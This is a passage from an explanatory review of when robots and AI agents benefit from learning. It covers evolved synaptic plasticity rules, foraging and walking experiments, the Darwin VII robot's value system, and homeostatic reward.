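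Engineers also learn more from testing a robot whose controller stays fixed. If a controller completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials, as long as real use resembles the tests. Once the robot changes its weights, the test results apply to a controller it no longer has, which is one reason certification is harder for robots that learn.

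A robot that learns by trial and error also risks damaging its body. A real walker may need a new knee joint after a fall, whereas a simulated one can just be reset. The forager in the earlier example needed six harmful contacts to learn to avoid green. A designer who knew that green was poisonous could have prevented all six by building that knowledge in.

### When learning is not worth its cost

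These arguments suggest that agents should learn only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina use simulated evolution to find when that is the case. The foods are the mixtures of ingredients described earlier. Their values switch at random between two environments, and the researchers vary how much the environments differ.

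In the first experiments, the agent doesn't move. It receives a food as a list of ingredient quantities, multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds up the results to predict the food's value. It then receives the true value plus some random noise, and updates its weights. At birth, each weight is the average of that ingredient's values in the two environments, so even an agent that never learns has sensible inherited expectations.

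The researchers did not choose the learning rule themselves. For a quantity x, a prediction y and a reward R, they allowed any rule of the form

change in weight = η × [R × (θ₁xy + θ₂y + θ₃x + θ₄) + θ₅xy + θ₆y + θ₇x + θ₈]

where η is the learning rate. Evolution set the eight coefficients and η. In each generation, the best tenth of the agents survived and slightly altered copies of them replaced the rest. Across a wide range of environments, θ₃ went to about 1, θ₅ to about -1 and the others to about 0, which leaves

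change in weight = learning rate × input × (reward - prediction)

Engineers have used this rule, called the delta rule, since 1960. It avoids one defect of the plain three-factor rule, which keeps strengthening a connection through a hundred rewards in a row. With the delta rule, the weight stops growing once the prediction is right, because the term in brackets is then zero.

The evolved learning rate depended on three features of the environment:

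- It rose with the distance between the two environments, because the inherited average was then further from the truth in both.
- It fell as the reward became noisier. When the environments were fairly similar and the noise was high, it fell to about zero, so the best agents kept their inherited weights for life.
- It first rose and then fell with the speed of change. When switches were rare, a low rate gave slow but accurate learning. More frequent switches called for faster learning, and when they became too frequent the rate dropped again and eventually reached zero.

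A simpler case, which is not from their paper, shows why. Suppose there is one food, whose value flips between +1 and -1 every 100 steps. An agent that always predicts 0 has a squared error of 1 at every step. A second agent uses the delta rule with a rate of 0.1, and its reward readings have noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Just after a flip its prediction is wrong by about 2, and the error then shrinks by a tenth at each step. The average squared error due to this delay is

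(4 + 4 × 0.9² + 4 × 0.9⁴ + ...) / 100 ≈ 4 / (0.19 × 100) ≈ 0.21

The noise adds only 0.25² × 0.1 / 1.9, or about 0.003, so the learner is far better than the fixed agent.

If the standard deviation of the noise rises to 6, the noise alone adds about 1.9 to the error at a learning rate of 0.1, and the learner does worse than an agent that knows nothing. Lowering the rate to 0.01 reduces the noise term to 0.18, but the agent then learns so slowly that the delay adds 0.93, for a total of 1.11. No learning rate above zero gets the error below 1. Learning stops helping when the standard deviation reaches about 5.

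The same calculation reproduces the rise and fall with the speed of change. With the noise back at 0.25, the best rate is about 0.08 if the value flips every 10,000 steps, 0.5 if it flips every 100 and 0.9 if it flips every 10. But if it flips every four steps or faster, the best rate is zero. Even an agent that copies the latest reading exactly is wrong by 2 once after each flip, and a squared error of 4 spread over four steps averages 1. (An agent that could count might predict the flips, but this one stores only a single number.)

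Giannakakis and colleagues got less consistent results in other settings. When the agent had to decide whether to eat a food instead of predicting its value, evolution produced a different rule, although the learning rate responded to the environment in much the same way. They then gave the agents bodies that moved in search of food, and evolved the network that controlled movement together with the learning rule. The learning rate still rose with distance and fell with frequent change, but the initial rise with the speed of change did not appear. The rules had almost no common pattern. Some agents learned ingredient values with the wrong sign and did just as well, because their movement networks had evolved to approach food they rated as bad. The researchers say they would need more data to draw firm conclusions about moving agents.

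The experiments with stationary agents also leave out a major disadvantage of learning. Those agents receive the noisy value of every food whatever they do, so they never have to eat poison to find out about it. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) includes this disadvantage. Its agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives a reward of 0. The other gives rewards that vary around an average, which is fixed within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes, with a mean of -1. The agent can find out whether that average is above 0 only by trying the uncertain option, which usually gives a negative reward.

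Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best number of trials and found two reasons to make none. The uncertain option may be better so rarely that it isn't worth checking, or the payoffs may be so noisy that the agent couldn't learn enough in time to benefit. The second reason is more surprising because it means an agent should sometimes rely on a built-in habit even when the right choice differs a lot between lifetimes.

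Suppose, to simplify their model, that ten trials reveal the average payoff. The agent loses 10 points on average during these trials. If the average payoff has a standard deviation of 1 between lifetimes, the uncertain option is better in 16% of them, and knowing when to use it gains the agent about 0.083 points per later choice. The agent then needs a lifetime of more than 130 choices to make up the loss. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, it needs about 2,400.

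They then trained networks with memory across many simulated lifetimes. They froze the weights within each lifetime, so the networks could learn only by in-context adaptation. In most conditions the networks behaved as the calculation predicted, either exploring and then settling on the better option or always taking the safe one. Near the boundary between the conditions that led to these two strategies, 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights split into explorers and non-explorers. A designer who trains just one network there could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether learning is worthwhile.

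The same thing happened in a small maze with a modest reward in a fixed place and larger ones in places that changed between lifetimes. Agents trained for very short lifetimes kept returning to the modest reward, while agents trained for longer ones searched for the larger rewards first. Engineers want robots to adapt quickly to avoid damage, so they train them for a short period of adaptation, but Lange and Sprekeler warn that this pushes the robots towards exploring too little or not learning at all.

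Some evidence from animals suggests that flexibility can reduce an animal's chance of survival. In *The quick are the dead*, Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) taught pheasant chicks where to find mealworms, for example under blue-bordered covers, and then moved the worms to the green ones. Of 154 birds they later released, 76 were still alive after 60 days, and the survivors had been about 30% slower to adjust to the switch. This may be because the site's feeders were always full, so a bird did well to choose one and stay near it. The study is correlational, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two years when the researchers analysed them separately. Among heavy birds, those that quickly learned the original association survived better.

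The ability to learn may also put an animal at a biological disadvantage, even when the animal doesn't use it. Madden and colleagues cite experiments in which fruit flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives and competed less well as larvae. But *What are the costs of learning?* found no loss of lifespan or fertility in parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly. The only sign of a disadvantage was that the wasps gradually lost their faster learning when the breeding programme stopped selecting for it.

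### The reply from the side of learning

Supporters of learning can accept all this and ask where the built-in knowledge came from. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of optimisation and each animal's learning as an inner one. He says the outer loop needed countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. A company that builds robots must get the same kind of knowledge from its engineers' foresight or from long training, and the world may be too big for either to cover. Zador suggests that training an artificial network corresponds as much to evolution as to an animal's learning.

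Learning may even help evolution produce useful instincts. In the Baldwin effect, individuals that can learn a useful behaviour survive long enough for their descendants to evolve it as an instinct. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, found in simulations that learning could make a behaviour several orders of magnitude more likely to become innate. The artificial genome of Shuvaev and colleagues depends on learning more directly, because in every cycle they fit it to weights the larger network has just learned. They acknowledge that biological inheritance doesn't work like this.

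Built-in knowledge also becomes a handicap when the future stops resembling the past. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives an example of innate behaviour: sea turtle hatchlings head for the water as soon as they emerge. They find it partly by moving towards the brightest part of the horizon, so streetlights on a beach can lead them inland. Shuvaev and colleagues saw milder failures of the same kind. Their digit-recognising network learned to classify clothes slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it had to unlearn the digits first. When they increased gravity by 50%, the simulated cheetah initially ran badly.

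The cheetah did recover faster than one that had inherited all its weights without compression, so some built-in knowledge was still useful. Another of their experiments suggests which kind. They used parts of a network trained to recognise objects such as cats and aeroplanes to start a network for reading house numbers. Reusing the first two layers, which detect simple visual features, made learning faster, but reusing the last two, which were more specific to the original objects, made it slower than starting from scratch. For a robot, this would favour building in knowledge of edges, gravity and the shape of its own body over a list of particular objects and their values.

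The decision not to learn is itself built-in knowledge, and it can go out of date. An agent designed for noise with a standard deviation of 6 should always predict 0. If a better sensor then reduces the noise to 0.25, that agent still has an average squared error of 1, while one that learns at the best rate would reduce it to about 0.07. Similarly, Lange and Sprekeler's agents did worse when their lives were longer or shorter than those they were trained for.

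An agent can also learn about some dangers without being injured itself. In the simulations of *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, all individuals at first learned only from their own experience. When the environment was dangerous, selection favoured those that learned from their parents. When it was also changeable, the most successful individuals learned by watching others as well. Similarly, a robot that had burned itself could warn another robot.

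Evolution can also pass on the means to learn a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Soltoggio and colleagues argue that human genes have evolved to produce recipes for learning a large variety of general skills. Giannakakis and colleagues' simulated evolution did this on a very small scale, in most environments passing on starting weights and a rule for correcting them.

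## Evolving the learning rule instead of the behaviour

Giannakakis and colleagues used simulated evolution to set a learning rule and find out when the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks. Other researchers use the same method to design agents. They search for a rule that produces good behaviour in an agent that starts with random weights, rather than programming the behaviour directly.

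The search for a learning rule uses two nested loops. The inner loop is a single simulated lifetime, in which an agent acts and changes its weights step by step according to the rule under test. The outer loop looks for better rules over many such lifetimes. After each lifetime, the researchers record how well the agent did and discard its weights. They keep the rules with the best scores, alter copies of them slightly and test these in new agents, often for hundreds of generations. They fix the rule when the search ends, so a robot that uses it later can change its weights but not the rule itself.

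Throwing the weights away is essential because, if later agents inherited them, the search could store a finished behaviour in the weights, as ordinary training does. But this means every agent has to learn everything again, so the method takes a lot of computation. Yaman and colleagues tested 30 rules per generation, each in five lifetimes of 20,000 steps, or 3 million steps per generation.

### From four rules to a research field

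*Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* (Floreano and Urzelai, 2000) proposed that a robot's artificial genome should contain mechanisms by which its parameters organise themselves, instead of the parameters. Floreano and Urzelai argued from experiments with physical robots that this encoding can solve more complex tasks than inherited weights and copes better with unpredictable changes. They also report that evolution selected self-organisation when they let the type of encoding evolve. Their networks were tiny by present standards. According to *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (Najarro and Risi, 2020), they had 12 neurons, 144 connections with random starting weights, and only four types of Hebbian rule. *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, a later paper by Urzelai and Floreano, concentrates on robots in new environments.

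In 2008 Andrea Soltoggio and co-authors added neuromodulation by evolving networks in which special neurons control plasticity elsewhere in the network. They used a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right arm, and changed the rewards during the agent's life. *Differentiable plasticity* (Miconi, Clune and Stanley, 2018) cites this work as evidence that neuromodulation improves evolved plastic networks.

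The survey *Born to Learn* later gave the field its name, evolved plastic artificial neural networks. In it, Soltoggio and colleagues say that these systems "rely the least on pre-programmed instructions". They also list open problems, such as how to set up experiments in which evolution discovers learning, and how to search the very large number of possible designs. Yaman and colleagues' foraging experiment is small enough to check the claim about preprogramming in detail.

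### A rule with eight entries

Yaman and colleagues wanted learning rules that a person could read. Each neuron in their network is either active or silent, so the two neurons joined by a connection can be in four combinations of states. Each combination can come with a reward or a punishment, which makes eight situations. For each situation, a rule strengthens the connection, weakens it or leaves it unchanged, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. The search also sets the learning rate. Every connection in the network follows the same rule.

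The forager's network has six inputs, 20 hidden neurons and three outputs, one for each move, and the output with the strongest activation determines the move. The agent lives through four seasons of 5,000 steps each. Yaman and colleagues ran the search 30 times and kept the ten best rules from each run. These 300 rules had only 15 distinct patterns, and 164 of them had the same one, which was also the best:

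| Input neuron | Output neuron | After a punishment | After a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | weaken | no change |
| active | silent | strengthen | no change |
| silent | active | no change | no change |
| silent | silent | no change | no change |

They compared it with other ways of controlling the forager, scored as before by correct items minus wrong ones.

| Controller | When it learns | Average score |
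|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded, with full knowledge | never | 67 |
| Hill climbing | offline, between lifetimes | 59 |
| Best evolved rule | during its lifetime | 50 |
| Hand-written rule: weaken active pairs after a punishment | during its lifetime | 42 |
| Hand-written Hebbian and anti-Hebbian rule | during its lifetime | 0.2 |

The last two rules show why it helps to change weights only after a punishment. The Hebbian and anti-Hebbian rule weakens active pairs after a punishment, just like the rule above it, but it also strengthens them after a reward. With that one addition, the score fell from 42 to 0.2 and the average number of collisions with walls rose from about 14 to about 603. (The two rules also had different learning rates, 0.04 and 0.01, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

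This fits Yaman and colleagues' suspicion that changing the weights after the agent has mastered the task does damage. An agent that forages well receives rewards constantly, so a rule that responds to rewards keeps changing its weights. A rule that responds only to punishments stops changing them when the agent stops making mistakes. When the season changes, the agent makes mistakes again and resumes learning, without having to be told about the change.

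The other useful entry strengthens connections from active inputs to silent outputs. The plain three-factor rule cannot do this, because it multiplies by the output's activity. Suppose that summer has just begun and green is good again, but the forager still turns away from it. This example leaves out the hidden neurons and the rescaling of weights, and the weight from "green" is 0.6 to turning away and 0.2 to approaching. The forager turns away and is punished. With a learning rate of 0.0375, the average for this rule, the first weight falls and the second rises by that amount, so the gap of 0.4 shrinks by 0.075 per mistake. The forager approaches green after six mistakes, whereas a rule that only weakened the wrong response would need eleven.

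The strengthening also made results more consistent. The standard deviation of the score was about 10 for the best evolved rule and 18 for the hand-written rule that only weakens. The three lowest-scoring of the 15 evolved patterns lack the strengthening entry.

The agent scored about 51 in its first summer, when it started from random weights, and 48 in the following winter, when it started with the wrong preferences. In the last two seasons it scored above 50 again. So having to unlearn the previous season's preferences lowered its score only slightly.

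The scores of 50 and 59 measure slightly different things. The evolved agent's score includes all the mistakes it made while learning, whereas hill climbing had about 1,000 rounds of offline practice for each season. Yaman and colleagues also copied the evolved agent's network during its lifetime, froze the copies and tested them separately. The best copies scored 61 in summer and 63 in winter and collected no wrong items. Much of the gap between 50 and the perfect forager's 67 therefore comes from mistakes the agent made while it was still learning.

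In their conclusion, Yaman and colleagues put the agents with evolved rules at about 74% of the performance of hill climbing. This doesn't match their foraging result, since 50 / 59 is 85%. It is closer to the result of their second task, where the evolved rule scored 31.88 and hill climbing 41.9, a ratio of 76%. (Measured against the hand-coded forager, the foraging result would be 75%.)

In that second task, the agent must catch ten moving prey and escape ten predators, and the two groups swap roles after 4,000 steps. All the evolved rules again strengthened connections from active inputs to silent outputs after a punishment. But the best ones also changed weights after rewards, and their learning rates were about ten times as high. Yaman and colleagues think the agent has to adjust faster because the other animals move at random. Learning only from punishment therefore suits the foraging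 task and its particular value signal, but shouldn't be taken for a general principle.

### The specification moves into the value signal

The main objection to calling such an agent free of preprogramming is that the evolved rule depends on a value signal that Yaman and colleagues wrote by hand. The signal comes from a table of 20 rows, each with one value for summer and one for winter, with values for the agent's actions as well as their outcomes. In summer, for example, when a green item is on the left, turning left is rewarded and going straight or turning right is punished. When nothing is in sight, going straight is rewarded and turning is punished, because the agent might otherwise circle in a small area. When a wall and an item are both in view, the item takes priority.

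Anyone who can write this table could probably also write the hand-coded forager that scores 67. The search solved the real problem of turning such signals into behaviour through thousands of small local changes. But the designers specified that green is good in summer, both in the value table and in the score that the outer loop uses to select rules. The specification has moved from the behaviour to the value signal. Soltoggio and colleagues' claim about preprogramming is therefore right about the weights but much too strong about values.

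A supporter of the approach could answer that a robot doesn't need such a detailed table. Its body can supply cruder signals, such as a punishment when something damages it and a reward when its battery charges, without anyone having to rate green items in advance.

The best evolved rule would fail if the forager received a signal only when it touched an item. The hot stove effect would then keep it away from green when summer returned. Yaman and colleagues make 2% of its moves random but exclude those moves from learning. Even if they included them, a chance taste of green would not help, because the rule changes nothing after a reward. The forager recovers in their experiment only because the table includes a punishment for ignoring good food. A search using contact signals would presumably find a different rule that responds to rewards and may be less stable.

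Soltoggio and van der Velde (2015), in *Neural plasticity for rich and uncertain robotic information streams*, make a broader version of this criticism. They say researchers often demonstrate plasticity on robots using heavily pre-processed, well-timed data that suit the learning rule, whereas realistic models have to cope with delayed rewards and ambiguous readings. They describe one robot that does better, CARL-SJR, which people train by stroking its touch-sensitive surface. It reliably learned to prefer certain directions of touch despite noisy, delayed signals. But its designers modelled its network on several brain areas instead of evolving it.

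### Gradient descent in the outer loop, and changes in wiring

The outer loop doesn't have to be evolution. Most modern networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates for each parameter which way a small change would reduce the error, and then makes that change. Miconi and colleagues showed that it can also tune how plastic each connection is. In their method, differentiable plasticity, every connection has a fixed part and a plastic part:

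effective weight = w + α × trace

new trace = (1 - η) × old trace + η × input activity × output activity

The trace starts each lifetime at zero and records how often the two neurons have recently been active together. Between lifetimes, gradient descent sets the fixed weight w, the coefficient α and the rate η. A connection with α = 0 does not change during a lifetime, and one with w = 0 depends entirely on experience.

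If w = 0.2, α = 0.5 and η = 0.1, ten steps in which both neurons are fully active raise the trace to 1 - 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 and the effective weight from 0.2 to about 0.53. If the neurons are then silent for 20 steps, the trace shrinks to 0.08 and the weight falls back to 0.24. So with this formula the agent forgets whatever it stops using. Miconi and colleagues offer a second formula that keeps traces indefinitely when the neurons are inactive.

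In one test, the network saw five patterns of 1,000 elements each and then had to complete one of them from half its elements. It got fewer than 1% of the elements wrong after about 200 training episodes. On an easier version with 50 elements, a plastic network of 51 neurons learned the task about 250 times faster than an LSTM with 2,050 neurons. An LSTM keeps its weights frozen but has an internal memory that lets it adapt in context. Miconi and colleagues acknowledge that Hebbian networks were already known to be good at this kind of task.

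They also tested an agent in a small maze with an invisible reward, whose location changed between lifetimes but stayed fixed within one. The agent had to find the reward and then return to it as often as possible in 250 steps. Networks with a separate α for each connection collected more reward than networks without plasticity or networks whose connections all shared one α. Here too, the designers decided what the reward was and fed it to the network as an input.

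Experience can also change which connections exist, which is called structural plasticity. *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which evolved functions set the probability of adding or removing each connection during the agent's lifetime. The latest reward influences the state of every connection, and the agent can start with random connections or none at all. In one task, food was at one end of a five-cell corridor and could change ends each time the agent returned to the middle. Networks that could rewire themselves did better than otherwise identical ones that could only adjust existing connections. In an example lifetime, new connections grew towards the output for the side that currently had food, while connections to the other output disappeared. This shows that such rewiring can work, but the corridor is even simpler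 than the forager's grid, so the result gives little evidence of how rewiring would scale.

### Learning to walk without a reward

In differentiable plasticity, connections differ in how plastic they are but follow the same Hebbian formula. Najarro and Risi gave every connection its own formula:

change in weight = η × (A × input × output + B × input + C × output + D)

In this ABCD rule, A is the Hebbian term, B and C let activity on just one side of a connection change its weight, and D makes the weight drift at a constant rate. Giannakakis and colleagues' formula has the same four terms, plus four more that are multiplied by the reward. Najarro and Risi left the reward out, so their simulated four-legged robot receives no value signal during its lifetime. Only the outer loop uses the distance the robot walks.

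The robot's network has 12,288 connections, so evolution had to set 61,440 numbers, five for each connection. Najarro and Risi selected rules by the average distance robots walked in 1,000 steps with an intact body and with a damaged right front leg. They then tested the robots with a damaged left front leg, which no robot had experienced during evolution. For comparison, they evolved a network with fixed weights on the same two bodies. The distances are averages over 100 trials, and the plastic network started each trial with new random weights.

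| Body | Used during evolution? | Plastic network | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | no | 452 | 68 |

The fixed network walked 40 to 50% further on the bodies it had trained on but hardly moved on the new one. The plastic network walked less than half its usual distance on the new body, but still much further than the fixed network. However, these are the best results from a single evolutionary run, and performance with the unseen damage varied widely. Najarro and Risi don't know why some rules worked with that damage and others did not.

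The rule took the robot from random weights to good ones in only 30 to 80 steps. When Najarro and Risi set a subset of the weights to zero mid-walk, performance dropped but recovered within a few steps.

A follow-up with R. B. Palm, *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (2020), repeated the experiment with more bodies and found the same pattern. Fixed weights were best on the four bodies used in training. Plastic networks and LSTMs did better on a fifth body, although the results varied a lot. Since LSTMs have frozen weights, the advantage on a new body doesn't seem to require changing weights.

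Without a value signal, the robot can adapt only to what its sensors detect. A shorter leg produces different joint angles and speeds, and the rule turns these into different weights. That is enough for walking, but it would not help the forager in a new season, because green items look the same whether they are food or poison. The network would need at least a sensor that detected the harm and a rule that had evolved to respond to it.

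Learning rules also differ in how much of the behaviour they could already contain. The eight-entry rule of Yaman and colleagues is the same for every connection, so it can hardly store a route or a preference for green. An ABCD rule with five numbers for every connection has five times as many parameters as the network it controls, and might contain the finished gait in another form. Making many connections share a rule would have excluded that possibility, but the follow-up's first attempt at this failed on both familiar and unfamiliar bodies.

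### Do the changing weights learn or keep time?

Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, examined what the weights do while a simulated robot walks. They also evolved an ABCD rule for each connection, and after every update they divided the weights in each layer by the largest one. When the rule acted at every time step, the weights of a running cheetah rose and fell in time with its legs. When the researchers paused the updates, the cheetah could no longer run, though it should have been able to continue if its weights had stored something it had learned. They conclude that in this setting evolution had tuned a joint rhythm of body and weights instead of a way of learning. This makes sense for a network with no other memory, because the changing weights are its only means of keeping time.

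They could avoid this by applying the rule a quarter as often and averaging the neurons' activity over ten steps. In most cases the weights then settled after a short initial phase, and pausing the updates did little harm. This version also scored higher, averaging 7,394, compared with 6,385 for the version that updated at every step. Networks with fixed weights and no memory, evolved in the same way, averaged roughly 3,200 to 3,500. PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning by gradient descent, reached 9,645 with a larger network.

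The cheetah recovered its gait after running into a hanging 50 kg weight. Its connection strengths changed for a while and then returned to almost exactly their earlier values.

Najarro and Risi's robot could walk after they froze its weights, so an ABCD rule doesn't always make an agent depend on continued updates. But an agent that succeeds with a damaged body hasn't necessarily learned something it can keep. Pausing the updates is an easy way to check, and other studies of plastic robots would be more informative if they included this test.

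Dittrich and colleagues also repeated the leg-damage test. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with its body intact and with either front leg shortened, then tested it with a rear leg shortened. PPO did much better than the plastic networks on the bodies used in training, but worse on the new ones. The slower updates gave no advantage here, and the weights oscillated in every run. The plastic networks also needed 6 billion training steps, compared with 1 billion for PPO.

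### Tests on physical robots

These were all simulations. Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, put evolved ABCD rules on two real legged robots. They say earlier transfers of evolved plasticity to real machines used much simpler wheeled robots.

Leung and colleagues' first robot resembles a dung beetle and has six legs and 18 motorised joints. They evolved three kinds of controller for it in simulation: a plastic network, a network with fixed weights and an LSTM. All three did about equally well in simulation, with the LSTM slightly ahead. They then ran the three best controllers of each kind on the physical robot for 20 seconds. The fixed networks and the LSTMs barely moved it, while the fastest plastic network made it walk at about 7 cm per second. The robot also began to walk when its feet touched the ground and stopped when somebody lifted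 it, although nobody had programmed this.

The second robot, which resembles a gecko, has four legs and 16 joints. It learned to walk in simulation on flat ground with an intact body. The physical robot walked at about 12 cm per second on a flat floor and 6 cm per second on wooden blocks of different heights. It still walked at about 5 cm per second with one leg locked in position and 4 cm per second with both front legs locked.

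This is the best evidence so far that evolved plasticity is useful outside a simulator. However, Leung and colleagues compared the three kinds of network only on the beetle, so nobody knows how a fixed network would have performed with the gecko's legs locked. Their simulated beetle had its weight distributed more evenly than the real one, and they say a more faithful model might have reduced the difference between the controllers. They also didn't vary friction, mass and terrain at random during training, which is the usual remedy for inaccurate simulators. The plastic networks worked despite the poor simulation while the other two kinds failed, but a conventional controller trained with such variation might have worked too.

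The LSTM failed even though it could also adapt in principle. Leung and colleagues suspect that this is because less of it can change. Evolution set a similar number of parameters for both networks, but the plastic network has 4,352 changing weights, while the LSTM has 120 changing memory values. If they are right, a frozen network with a much larger memory might do as well as the plastic one.

### Adaptation within the range of evolution

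The gecko shows that an evolved rule can cope with conditions it did not evolve under. But its task was still to walk forwards, as it was for the other legged robots here. Najarro and Risi's robot lost more than half of its usual distance after an unseen injury, even though that injury was the mirror image of one that evolution had covered. They expect robust adaptation to require evolution on a diverse set of bodies with random damage. Designers would still have to anticipate that range, though this is easier than listing every injury.

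None of these agents learned a new kind of task. Yaman and colleagues evolved separate rules for foraging and for catching prey, and the best rules for the two tasks differed in both their entries and their learning rates. A forager that had to switch to catching prey would keep a learning rate suited to stationary items, because its rule cannot change during its lifetime.

The lifetimes are also very short. The forager's is the longest at 20,000 steps, the simulated walkers had between 500 and 1,000 steps during evolution, and Leung and colleagues' comparison on the real beetle lasted 20 seconds. These experiments therefore don't show whether an evolved rule would still work after a month, or whether a robot would remember what it had learned months earlier. Longer lifetimes would make the search require much more computation, since the outer loop has to simulate each one in full.

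Dittrich and colleagues say that navigation, handling objects and difficult terrain remain open questions for their method. They hope to evolve networks with several stable sets of weights, so that a robot could switch between them when its surroundings suddenly change. They suggest triggering the switch with a reward signal, which somebody would have to specify.

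## Building in needs and curiosity, and letting the rest be learned

The forager can learn about green only if some signal shows whether its last contact was good or bad, whatever rule changes its weights. Many roboticists therefore focus on that signal. They would give an agent a few basic values, such as "damage is bad", "a low battery is bad" and "learning something is good", and let it learn from experience which things these values apply to.

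Building in needs is attractive mainly because designers know a robot's body far better than they know the world it will encounter. They can't list every object that might burn it, but every such object will raise the reading of the same temperature sensor. A short list of bodily values can therefore cover any number of objects, including some invented after the robot was built.

### Value systems in robots

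In robotics, an agent's value system is the part that supplies the signal. Krichmar and Röhrbein (2013), in *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots*, describe it as a basic assumption about what is good and bad for the agent. They add that value can come from reward, but also from harm, novelty, uncertainty or curiosity. One of Krichmar's robots had three signals: one modelled on dopamine for reward, one modelled on serotonin for avoiding harm, and one for novelty.

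Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, groups value systems by the theories of motivation behind them. Biological systems copy neuromodulation or bodily drives such as hunger. Cognitive systems use psychological ideas such as curiosity, and a few social systems concern how individuals behave when they interact. Merrick considers combining all three in one machine an open research problem.

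### Darwin VII: from taste to sight

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and his colleagues tried the biological approach on Darwin VII, a wheeled robot with a camera, two microphones and a gripper. A simulated brain of about 20,000 neural units and 450,000 connections ran on separate computers and controlled the robot by radio. Krichmar and Edelman presented the robot in *Machine Psychology* (2002), and Edelman reviewed the work in *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (2007).

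The robot's enclosure contained metal blocks 6 cm wide. Whenever it gripped one, it measured how well the block conducted electricity, which the designers called the block's taste. Good-tasting blocks conducted well, had stripes on top and emitted a tone of 3.9 kHz. Bad-tasting blocks conducted poorly, had white blobs on top and emitted a tone of 3.3 kHz.

The designers fixed a few reactions in advance. The robot moved forward by default, steered towards objects that stood out from the background, backed away from walls and gripped any block that entered its gripper. A good taste triggered an approach response and a bad taste an avoidance response. At first no sight or sound was strong enough to trigger either response, so the robot picked up good-tasting and bad-tasting blocks equally often.

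When the robot gripped a striped block, the neurons that responded to stripes were active, and the good taste activated the approach neurons. The taste also activated the value system, which broadcast a signal to the visual, auditory and motor areas. The signal peaked about a second later and amplified changes in the connections there, so the link from "stripes" to "approach" grew stronger. After enough blocks, the sight of stripes could trigger approach before the robot tasted anything, and the sight of blobs could trigger avoidance.

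Unlike the value signal in the three-factor rule, the one in Edelman's formula doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Both tastes activate the value system, so its signal mainly determines when the robot learns, while what it learns depends on the response the taste has just triggered.

The group trained seven versions of Darwin VII, which shared one body but started with different random connections. After encountering ten good and ten bad blocks, they responded correctly more than 90% of the time. They kept gripping striped blocks but backed away from blobbed ones without tasting them. HPCwire (2000), which called the robot NOMAD, reported that it became choosy over about an hour.

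Sights and sounds could also come to activate the value system itself, because their connections to it were plastic. This allows second-order conditioning, which *Machine Psychology* lists among the robot's abilities. Once stripes have acquired value, for example, a tone that regularly accompanies them can acquire it too, even if the robot never hears that tone while tasting a block. Taste, which is hard-wired, can therefore give value to things several steps removed from it.

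Edelman says the robot learned to categorise signals "without a priori instruction". This is accurate as far as the link between pattern and taste is concerned. Nothing in the robot connected blobs with a bad taste, and Edelman mentions that the group also studied what happened when they swapped the tastes, though he gives no figures. (The robot's remaining errors may have been useful there, since an occasional mistaken grip counteracts the hot stove effect.)

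The claim is less accurate for vision because, as with Su's sorting robot, the designers decided in advance what the robot could learn about. They built detectors for blobs, horizontal lines and vertical lines into its first visual area, and these were the features that distinguished the blocks. Its camera image was in shades of grey, so it could not have learned to tell red blocks from equally bright green ones.

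The designers' choice of good and bad tastes was arbitrary. In an interview with Web of Stories, Edelman said of an earlier robot, Darwin IV, that high conductivity could just as well have been the bad taste. Darwin VII did not use electricity from the blocks, and bad blocks did not harm it. Its designers therefore invented its values, just as Yaman and colleagues invented the table for their forager, although two tastes are much quicker to specify than 20 situations in two seasons.

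Edelman's group used the same method to attach value to a place. A later robot, Darwin X, had to find a platform that its camera could not distinguish from the floor. An infrared sensor activated the value system only when the robot reached the platform. Nine versions of the robot each made 16 attempts, and the median search time fell from 532 seconds in the first four attempts to 224 seconds in the last four.

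### Homeostatic reward

A designer can make the value signal less arbitrary by tying it to something the robot's body actually needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil physiological needs. Their theory treats the internal state of an animal as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable that the body regulates, such as energy or water. Drive, as *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* summarises their definition, is the distance between this point and the set point. An outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive:

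reward = drive before - drive after

Suppose that drive is the squared distance from the set point, that the set point for energy is 100, and that a meal adds 20. At a level of 60 the drive is 40² = 1,600. The meal raises the level to 80, where the drive is 20² = 400, so the reward is 1,200. The same meal is worth less to an agent that needs it less:

| Level before | Drive before | Level after | Drive after | Reward |
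|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 80 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 0 |
| 95 | 25 | 115 | 225 | -200 |

In this agent, the value of a meal is not stored anywhere but depends on the relation between the meal and the body at that moment. Animals appear to need something similar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* argues that the reinforcing value of a nutrient should depend on appetite, and that most theories of reinforcement learning ignore where primary rewards come from.

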